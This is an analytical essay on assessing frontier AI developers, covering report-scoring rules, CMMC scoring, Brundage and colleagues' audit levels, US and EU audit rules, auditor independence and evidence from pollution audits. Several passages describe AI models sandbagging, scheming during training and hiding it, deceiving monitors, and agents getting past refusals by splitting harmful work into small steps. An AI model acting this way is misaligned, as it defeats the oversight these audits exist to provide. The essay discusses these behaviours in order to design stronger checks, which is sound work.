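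- Report A: 22 × 0.5 = 11 points out of 22, or 50%
- Report B: (11 × 1) + (11 × 0) = 11 points out of 22, or 50%

Report A includes some information on every topic. Report B may leave out which model version Tarnbrook tested, which tools the model had and how uncertain the result is. The percentage doesn't show this difference.

Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. At 80%, a report needs 17.6 of 22 points, so it can leave four criteria blank if it gets full credit on the other 18. In general, with *n* equally weighted criteria and a pass mark of *p*, a report can leave out up to *n* × (1 − *p*) of them, rounded down. Only a pass mark above 21/22, or about 95.5%, would exclude every report with a blank, and Report A, which has no blanks, would then fail by a wide margin.

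A drafter who wants a minimum therefore has to write it as a separate rule, such as "at least half a point on every applicable criterion, whatever the total". Under that rule, Report A passes and Report B fails. The same caution applies to the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to company frameworks, because they are weighted averages and a framework with a respectable total may still contain nothing on an important criterion.

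### How CMMC scores defence contractors

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) combines a score with separate rules about which gaps are acceptable. It applies to contractors that handle certain unclassified but non-public information. The regulation, Part 170 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets 15 requirements at Level 1, 110 at Level 2 and a further 24 at Level 3 (eCFR, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, 2024).

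Despite the name, these levels are duty tiers, because the department picks one for each contract according to the type of information involved. In a contractor's full status, such as "Conditional Level 2 (Self)", "Level 2" is the duty tier, "Conditional" is the compliance level, and "(Self)" means that the contractor assessed itself.

The scoring rules are in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*. At Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points, the same as the number of requirements, and loses points for each one it hasn't met:

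- 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information
- 3 points if the gap has a specific and confined effect on security
- 1 point if the effect is limited or indirect

The regulation lists 42 requirements worth five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. Two others carry a deduction of three or five points, depending on how much the contractor has done. The last requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because an assessor can't complete the assessment without it. A contractor that had only this plan would score −203.

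Only the two requirements with a variable value allow partial credit. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A contractor loses five points if no users have it and three if only remote users and administrators do. The other is encryption, where the contractor loses five points for having none and three for using a type that hasn't passed the federal validation process. The assessor marks every other requirement "met" or "not met". Draft documents don't count as evidence, and a plan to close a gap doesn't earn the points back.

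A contractor with fewer than 110 points can still get conditional status if it lists its gaps in a "plan of action and milestones" and meets several conditions. Section 170.21, *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, requires a score of at least 88, which is 0.8 times the number of requirements. Ancitus explains in a guide to the rule that the contractor can't defer any requirement worth more than one point, except encryption that is in use but not validated. It also can't defer anything Level 1 already requires, according to The Net Effect's *Understanding POA&Ms in CMMC 2.0*.

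Conditional status lasts at most 180 days, a limit the department repeated in its contracting rule in the Federal Register (2025). To get final status, the contractor needs another assessment, covering only the requirements it had not met.

These rules produce some results that look odd if one considers only the score:

| The contractor's gaps | Score | Level 2 status |
|---|---|---|
| 22 one-point items, all of which it can defer | 88 | Conditional |
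| Four five-point items | 90 | None |
| No multi-factor authentication | 105 | None |
| Multi-factor authentication only for remote users and administrators | 107 | None |
| Encryption in use but not validated | 107 | Conditional |

The contractor with 105 points has only one gap, but it could let an attacker with one stolen password into the network. The contractor with 88 points has 22 gaps, each with a limited or indirect effect. The weights alone wouldn't produce this result, because a contractor with four five-point gaps still has 90 points, which is above the threshold. It fails only because of the restriction on what it can defer.

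A contractor can score 110 even if some controls don't work on the day of the assessment. The assessor marks a requirement with a temporary deficiency as met if the contractor has an operational plan that shows progress in correcting it. Requirements that don't apply also count as met, whereas Reed and colleagues left inapplicable criteria out of the total. The department's chief information officer can also accept a different security measure as equally effective. This equivalence clause requires prior approval, which makes it stricter than the clause on security measures in the EU's Code.

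### The case for and against levels

Levels let weaker firms take part before they fully comply. TrustedSec's *CMMC Conditional Status* explains that a contractor with conditional status can handle the protected information while it completes the remaining work. The department gets a supplier it would otherwise have to turn away, and the supplier earns income while it finishes that work.

Partial scores also show progress. If Tarnbrook moves from nothing to the minimum on ten of 22 criteria, its STREAM score rises by 23 percentage points. On a pass-or-fail scale, it would fail both before and after. McCaslin and colleagues included the half point for a similar reason. They wanted to recognise developers that make an honest effort, and an incomplete report can still contain information that others can act on.

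CMMC's recent history suggests that a lower level may not help the weakest firms much. In July 2026 the department suspended the next phase, which would have required many more third-party audits, because compliance costs were driving companies out of defence work, as CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reported. The head of a five-person company later told a congressional subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for Level 2 preparation, the assessment and any necessary repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Conditional status does little to reduce such a bill, because the contractor still needs nearly all the expensive controls on the first day and must add the rest within 180 days.

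The same witness opposed lowering the standard. He wanted the department to mark sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer companies would fall in the duty tier and have to meet the standard. This seems the better remedy where a small firm has heavy duties only because someone marked too much information as sensitive, but it wouldn't help a small AI developer whose model is dangerous.

One objection to levels is that the lowest one becomes the norm. Once the minimum is officially recognized, a firm gains little from exceeding it unless customers or regulators reward it for doing so. Neither scheme provides much evidence of this. In the STREAM comparison, no AI report earned full credit on eight of the 16 criteria that at least one report at least partly met, but the companies wrote those reports before the half point existed, so it could not have influenced them.

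Contractors' reaction to the CMMC suspension is slightly more informative, although it concerns who checks compliance more than how much a firm has to do. In a summer 2026 survey by the security firm Redspin, 78.2% of contractors said they were continuing towards certification or already had a third-party certificate at Level 2. The other 21.9% had delayed certification or slowed down considerably, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). These figures suggest that most firms don't immediately cut back to the government's minimum. But Redspin's vice president is a lead CMMC assessor, and many subcontractors had little choice, since only 10.6% said the larger companies they supply had paused their own CMMC requirements.

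The other objection is that firms will advertise a partial pass as a pass. Tarnbrook could truthfully announce that its report "meets the STREAM minimum on every criterion", and few readers would know that McCaslin and colleagues consider such a report insufficient for independent scrutiny. CMMC protects against this better, at least when contractors report their scores honestly. The official status includes the word "Conditional", expires, and can be looked up by contracting officers in a government database. Drafters of AI standards could easily copy these features. They could also replace "minimum" with a less flattering word, such as "incomplete".

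### Tarnbrook's report under both methods

Suppose Tarnbrook reports on its cyber test of 40 tasks. An AI model graded the attempts and no people took the test for comparison, so 22 STREAM criteria apply. The report is detailed, but it leaves out the prompts, tools and time Tarnbrook gave the tested model to draw out its abilities.

To grade the same report in the style of CMMC, a drafter has to invent weights. In this example, the report loses five points for the missing description, because without it a reader can't tell a weak model from a badly equipped one. It loses one point for each criterion on which Tarnbrook reached only the minimum, since CMMC gives almost no partial credit. The maximum is 22 points, and the threshold is 80% of that, or 17.6.

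| Group of criteria | Tarnbrook's grades | STREAM points | CMMC-style deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 full | 3 out of 3 | 0 |
| Construction and grading | 5 full, 1 minimum | 5.5 out of 6 | 1 |
| Drawing out abilities | 2 full, 1 absent | 2 out of 3 | 5 |
| Performance | 2 full, 1 minimum | 2.5 out of 3 | 1 |
| Comparison | 2 full | 2 out of 2 | 0 |
| Conclusions | 4 full, 1 minimum | 4.5 out of 5 | 1 |
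| Total | 18 full, 3 minimum, 1 absent | 19.5 out of 22 (89%) | 8, which leaves 14 out of 22 (64%) |

The report fails under the CMMC-style rules because its score is too low and Tarnbrook can't defer a five-point item. Its 89% average looks excellent and is far above anything Reed and colleagues found in 2025, but the failing result is more useful to a regulator because a reader would need the missing description to spot an artificially low score.

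The CMMC method would be too harsh on Report A, however, because it would count all 22 of its half points as failures. The method's 180-day deadline also suits a computer network better than a model report. A contractor can repair its network while it continues to work, but if Tarnbrook takes 180 days after a release to explain its test, people will have been using the model for six months, and Tarnbrook can't withdraw the model if it has let anyone download the weights.

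A drafter could combine the two methods as follows:

> Before releasing a model, the developer shall meet at least the minimum on every applicable criterion and earn full credit on the criteria covering the model version, the active safeguards, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and statistical uncertainty. It shall earn full credit on the remaining criteria within 30 days of release. Until it does, it shall label the report "incomplete" and list the gaps on the first page.

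Under this rule, Tarnbrook can't release the model with its 89% report. If it adds a full description of its prompts, tools and time limits, it can release the model with an "incomplete" report and has 30 days to finish the other three criteria. Report A would also need improvement before a release, but only on the four named criteria.

Even with a complete report, Tarnbrook would still have to meet the cyber duty's conditions for releasing a dangerous model.

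## Choosing who checks and how deeply

Tarnbrook's report on its cyber test could earn full credit on every criterion and still misstate the score, because readers can't see the logs. A drafter who wants someone to check the logs must decide who that should be and, separately, how much else they may see.

### From self-assessment to inspection

A self-assessment costs the least. Tarnbrook's engineers know the model best, and confidential information stays inside the company. The weakness is that these engineers work for the company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system that relied too heavily on the manufacturer's own certification.

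An internal audit team is further removed from the product and reports directly to the board, so the managers whose work it checks can't quietly shelve its findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) presents such a team as a complement to outside evaluations and a way to give boards and regulators more confidence in a company's controls. The team can look at internal systems all year round, which few outsiders can. But its members still depend on the company for their salaries, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own.

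The next option is an outside evaluator under contract. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". In practice, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence the timing and scope of their work and what they published.

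A government can demand access that a contractor has to negotiate. The AI Act mentions access through an API (an interface for sending a model requests) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An April 2026 draft would let the European Commission's evaluators examine model weights and hosting infrastructure, with every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed this because tests through an API alone can't reveal some systemic risks. The draft may have changed since.

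Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that giving one institution all the oversight would concentrate too much power. The state would set the rules on independence, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. It would still need officials who understand audits well enough to recognize negligence.

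### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access granted at the levels below it. The readiness dates are their estimates from that month, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. The costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Readiness | Rough cost |
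|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning and output probabilities; an overview of safeguards; an organisation chart and written statements about training | Possible now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Some access to model internals; the model without any safeguards; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
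| AAL-3, high | Several years for the lead auditor | Full access to the internals of all models; training data; logs with cryptographic proof of origin; any system, decision or relevant employee; internal safety communications | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; deployment settings; full access for several independently selected teams; inspections of buildings at short notice | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

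The next table shows what auditors do with this access.

| Level | Methods | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming, document review, interviews with key staff | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
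| AAL-2 | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking for deliberate underperformance by the model, comparing governance records with staff accounts | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use, research on how the models work internally, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting; significant safety gaps; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware from suppliers |
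| AAL-4 | Hardware checks, including destructive tests of samples; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification tools themselves | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and systems without safeguards | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's formal statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceptive. The first two levels are therefore better at finding mistakes than fraud. AAL-3 would catch most fraud, though Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. They modelled AAL-4 on the verification of arms control treaties and suggest that an agreement between the US and China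 on AI safety might need it.

A lower-level audit can also be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four forms, each of which could happen at Tarnbrook:

- The auditor tests the public model, while a more dangerous one runs inside the company.
- Tarnbrook connects the model to a new tool or relaxes a filter after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.
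- The model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but helps with them when an agent breaks the same work into many small steps.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not.

The proposed remedy is to audit the whole company and check each part as often as it changes. An auditor might review governance once or twice a year, examine a new model when the company trains or releases it, and monitor the deployed product automatically. A certificate would state the model version and settings it depends on, and would lapse when they changed materially.

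### Level 1 as the minimum, level 2 for the leaders

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors can already work at this level, it costs the least, and a few weeks of outside testing still provide evidence that a self-assessment can't. They concede that standards in some other fields wouldn't count such a short engagement as an audit.

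They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For example, they suggest this group could include any company that in the past year released a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. Closer checking is justified where a mistaken audit would do more harm or where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. They do not yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 because neither was feasible when they wrote.

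The attack on Hugging Face strengthens the case for AAL-2, because it began in one of OpenAI's internal test environments. An AAL-1 auditor, who examines one system and the decisions about it, would have had little reason to look there. An AAL-2 auditor could have asked for records of earlier incidents and interviewed the people who ran the tests. The auditor might then have found the weakness, but only if they had sampled that part of the company.

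Some evaluators want access to the training process too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in July 2026 that a model might begin to scheme partway through training and learn to hide it before anyone tests the finished version. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and the developer's responses to warning signs. These checks could run alongside training without delaying a release. Apollo stands to benefit, since it intends to offer such assessments itself, but none of the AAL-1 methods would test its hypothesis.

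### Whether any audit has claimed a level

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They assigned that level themselves, and three of them work at METR. Since then, no auditor appears to have published a report that states the level of its audit, and two outside reviews from August 2026 show why assigning one can be hard.

In METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. They had far more access than an API provides, but AAL-2 takes months and covers much more of the company. According to MINT Research, the scope agreed with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

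The other review was a pilot by AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage leads. AVERI and partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models in a "double-blind" evaluation, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as keeping the test questions hidden from the developer. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The pilot tested a method of access and didn't review Google's wider practices. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute doesn't mainly aim to be an auditor, although it plans pilots.

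A company that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" today is using a label that no official body awards. To check the claim, a reader would have to compare the audit's duration, access and methods with the published description of AAL-2.

### The AI Act's two routes for high-risk systems

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act provides two routes, self-assessment and outside assessment, for "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. It does not apply to general-purpose models as such.

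Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, without outside review. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets the applicable rules.

Under the other route, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. It can run further tests, issues a certificate if the system passes, and returns for periodic audits.

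The choice of route depends on the system:

- For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits, providers use internal control.
- For biometric systems on the list, such as remote face recognition, the provider can choose either route if it has fully applied the official harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it generally needs a notified body.
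- For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in those rules, which often involves a notified body.

A company that supplies a lender with software for underwriting loans can normally do its own assessment. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) incorrectly reported that uses such as this require an external assessment.

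A provider that needs a notified body generally chooses and pays it. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, however, a public supervisor acts as the notified body. The public can find most listed high-risk systems in an EU database, but the full technical file goes only to the authorities and any notified body.

The biometric rule offers drafters a useful idea, which is to let a provider check itself if it follows the agreed method and require an outside check if it doesn't. The card-payment standard limits self-assessment in a similar way.

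If Tarnbrook built a hiring tool on its model, it could truthfully say the tool had passed its EU conformity assessment even though nobody outside the company had examined it. Readers would also learn nothing from that statement about the model's cyber capability.

### The American rules and pledges of 2026

Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from January 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law regulates the auditor's access and how results are kept and published. These are compliance audits, so a framework with a lax threshold for dangerous cyber capability could still pass. A yearly audit also suits slow-changing matters such as governance better than a model that Tarnbrook updates every few weeks.

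California regulates auditors without requiring developers to hire one. According to Mondaq, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and from 2029 it will require anyone in California who offers or conducts a "covered" audit to register. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the audited subject at the same company in the previous 12 months. The report must describe its limitations and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

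SB 813 adds a voluntary tier. A registered auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation by showing the state that it has expertise in AI risks and how to measure them. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit by one of these organisations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives developers a reason to pay for an audit, though nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give it.

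Nine days later, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers. The registry's opening date is less clear because Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also commissioned advice on placing verifiers inside frontier companies, which neither law requires.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses some of the same issues but isn't legally binding. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the National Law Review, the accord describes four layers: the company has controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outsider checks them again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't define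 "independent" or set qualifications for auditors, and it carries no penalties.

Some developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to this and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator can notice a problem before a yearly auditor would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four matters the contract should settle: access rights, the handling of sensitive information, independence, and legal protection for the evaluator. A developer with too much control over the evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment.

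| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor checks | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently the developer, which commissions the audit | Compliance with the law | A summary |
| California, AB 1405 | Apparently the company, from the state's registry | Controls needed to comply with state law | The auditor's registry details; no stated duty to publish the report |
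| California, SB 813 | Apparently the company, if it wants a recognised verifier | AI risks, as well as the controls above | No stated duty to publish the audit; verifiers report yearly to the state on methods and funding |
| White House accord | The company partners with an auditor; no rule on payment | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Nothing required |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

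None of these schemes clearly takes the choice of auditor away from the company, so the rules on independence matter a great deal.

### AEF-1 and the independence of auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations of AI systems. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. The forum wants evaluators and developers to use it when they draft contracts. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Brundage and colleagues also cite it as requiring that payment not depend on the result and that the evaluator be free to choose the metrics, the ways of drawing out the model's abilities, and the criteria for success or failure.

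If Tarnbrook hired an evaluator on these terms, it couldn't offer a bonus for a low cyber score or insist that the evaluator use only Tarnbrook's 40 tasks. But it could still decline to rehire the evaluator next year. Brundage and colleagues accept that a fixed fee doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor may believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding.

Outsiders will also struggle to check whether an evaluation met the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to real evaluation projects and could judge access and independence only from outward signs, because the contract terms weren't public. A drafter who refers to AEF-1 should require the parties to publish the terms that affect independence, but let them redact real secrets.

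Brundage and colleagues propose more than disclosure. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting. People who move between developers and auditors would have a waiting period. The requirements get stricter at higher levels, and at AAL-3 the audited company could no longer pay the auditor directly.

### Cost, secrecy, scarce auditors and capture

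Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, a $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost 0.12% of revenue and a $1 million AAL-2 audit 0.2%. If Tarnbrook's yearly revenue were $100 million, the AAL-2 audit would cost it 1%, and its staff would also have to spend time on it. Automation may reduce these costs, and California must let companies reuse work from similar audits after checking for gaps. But an audit of management processes under ISO 42001, one of the standards Mondaq mentions, can't replace a test of what the model can do.

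Developers have a stronger reason to worry about secrecy, since an auditor with access to weights or unpublished methods could leak them. Brundage and colleagues respond that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. AI auditors could likewise work on company premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that penalize leaks.

The double-blind pilot went further by protecting both sides. The test ran inside an encrypted computing environment, where the evaluators couldn't copy the weights and Google couldn't read the questions. But MINT Research reports that the parties couldn't inspect all of the code, and that Google's own services helped verify that the environment was genuine. The method also doesn't help an auditor who needs to interview staff or find out why a manager approved a release.

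Stricter independence rules worsen the shortage of auditors. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An AI audit firm with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and there are few other frontier developers it could take on.

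Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways around this. A lead auditor could coordinate specialist firms, and a recent employee of the audited company could do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. They also propose an accreditation programme to increase the number of auditors without lowering quality. Until there are more qualified auditors, a law that requires deep audits of many companies at once would probably lead to shallow ones.

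The most serious objection is that auditors come to serve the companies that pay them. The Transparency Coalition, which favours audits, notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books, and presents this as a reason for auditors to be careful. But the firm approved the books despite its valuable reputation. Brundage and colleagues list Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

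Several proposals would separate paying for an audit from choosing the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This would weaken the tie between an auditor and any one client, but the fund would need independent managers because the forum belongs to the companies under assessment. Brundage has also raised a rule under which companies "can pay but not select", which resembles one that researchers tested with pollution auditors in India. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

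A regulator could assign auditors from an accredited list, charge developers a standard fee and rotate the auditors every few years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that rotation can reduce familiarity and the risk of capture. But each new team would have to spend time learning the company's systems, which is a problem when auditors are scarce. A reasonable compromise might be to rotate the lead auditor and keep some of the specialists.

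### What Tarnbrook could say about its cyber test

Suppose Tarnbrook's model solves 12 of the 40 tasks in its own cyber test, well below the threshold of 20 at which the company must treat it as dangerous. After an AAL-1 audit with a favourable result, Tarnbrook could truthfully say:

> In March 2027, an outside evaluator tested version 4.1 of our model through an API for three weeks, with our safety filters on and off. Using its own tasks, it found no evidence that the model can carry out a damaging cyberattack without expert help. It relied on our account of how we trained the model and did not examine our other models. We chose and paid the evaluator.

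Tarnbrook could not say that the evaluator had confirmed its score of 12, because the evaluator ran different tasks. It also could not say that the model lacks the capability, since three weeks may not be enough to find the tools and prompts that bring it out.

After an AAL-2 audit, it could say more:

> Between January and June 2027, an outside auditor repeated 15 of our 40 cyber tasks on version 4.1 and got results consistent with ours. It examined samples of our logs, tested the model without its safeguards and interviewed the staff who approved the release. It found that we had followed our release procedure and that customers use the same version we tested. It did not examine every system and cannot rule out deliberate concealment.

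Both statements include the version because a new version would need new evidence. They don't justify the labels "certified safe" or "an AAL-2 company", since the level applies to a particular audit.

The AAL-2 audit could also go badly for Tarnbrook. The auditor might discover that Tarnbrook had given the model poor tools, and that the model solves 23 tasks with better ones. Tarnbrook could still truthfully advertise that it had undergone an AAL-2 audit, but it would have to treat the model as dangerous.

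## Whether levels and audits change what firms do

If Tarnbrook expected an auditor to repeat its cyber test, it might give the model proper tools from the start. Much of the case for audits and levels depends on firms responding this way. The best evidence on whether they do comes from studies of factories, where researchers could compare promises and audit reports with pollution records.

### Responsible Care, a pledge without penalties

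The US chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after accidents had turned the public against the industry. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required every member to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

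The codes told firms to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but did not specify what level of pollution was acceptable. The pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases, and each firm chose its own target and means. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could have satisfied this code by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

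King and Lenox tested two theories about such a programme. The first is that firms improve even without penalties, because peers embarrass the laggards, new values spread and members share what works. The second is that firms with poor records join to benefit from the other members' reputation, adopt the codes on paper and change little, so that membership makes it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones.

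The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, in which US factories must report their yearly releases of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Participating firms numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Since big plants emit more than small ones, they then compared each plant with others in the same line of business:

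> relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size, industry and year

A plant that scores above zero on this scale is dirtier than its peers, and it improves when its score falls from one year to the next.

The firms that joined were larger, better known and dirtier for their size and industry than those that stayed out. After 1990, they also improved more slowly. Membership was associated with 0.045 less improvement a year, about 11% of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the estimate was −0.070, but it was no longer statistically significant. With that method, the effect of membership can be estimated only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.01, which is consistent with harm or no effect but hardly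 with a substantial benefit.

Another test asked whether emissions fell faster after the programme began than before. The members' figures below add two of the published coefficients.

| Method | Non-members' gain in yearly improvement after 1990 | Members' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, compared with one another | 10.8 percentage points | 1.7 points |
| Firms, each compared with itself | 11.9 points | 1.1 points |
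| Plants, compared with one another | 13.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Plants, each compared with itself | 19.3 points | 10.7 points |

King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before. The figures for firms support this, but those for plants suggest that members did speed up. Non-members gained more in all four rows. One possible explanation is that the programme directed public attention towards the firms outside it.

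The study's models explain only a small part of the differences in improvement, and it measured toxic releases but not worker accidents or emergency planning, which the codes also covered. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. These changes came after the period that King and Lenox studied.

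There are only a handful of AI developers, compared with 1,500 chemical firms, but that may not make them easier to police. King and Lenox discuss a similarly small group, the US nuclear operators, whose industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a reputation for reducing the risk of accidents. But government regulation limited competition between the operators, and the institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. AI developers compete much harder than the nuclear operators did. Antitrust law may also limit how far an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum can punish its members, as it limited the chemical association.

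### When firms follow through on promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) compares facilities that regulators watched closely with those they left alone, a comparison that Responsible Care does not offer. It covers US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

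Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement", even though the finding about threats may look like an argument against sanctions. A firm that promises reform to escape a penalty may want only the promise on record, and firms that volunteer without a threat may already have meant to improve. The study observed firms' choices without random assignment, so it can't fully separate the effect of the firms' circumstances from the effect of their character.

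For AI, the part about competitors matters most. Tarnbrook has less reason to cut its six weeks of testing if it knows a regulator is also examining the rival that would otherwise test for two days. The result about past compliance is harder to apply because frontier developers have had binding safety duties only since 2025 and 2026. But it suggests that a regulator should keep a record of broken promises and give a developer with several less freedom to assess itself.

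### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of polluting plants since 1996. Auditors measured each plant's air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants chose and paid their auditors, as AI developers usually do now.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report on a two-year experiment with a different system. It covered 473 plants, and 233 of them moved to the new system while the other 240 kept the old one. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, describes the changes:

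- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies re-measured pollution at randomly chosen plants.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

About 20% of the audits under the new system were checked again, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a Phys.org article. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the checkers came soon after the auditors and used the same equipment and procedures. They measured six water pollutants and three air pollutants.

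Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but the second checks showed that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of plants, when only 19% had such readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the reports from comparison plants falsely showed compliance. J-PAL also infers from the cost of a full audit that many auditors hadn't run all the tests.

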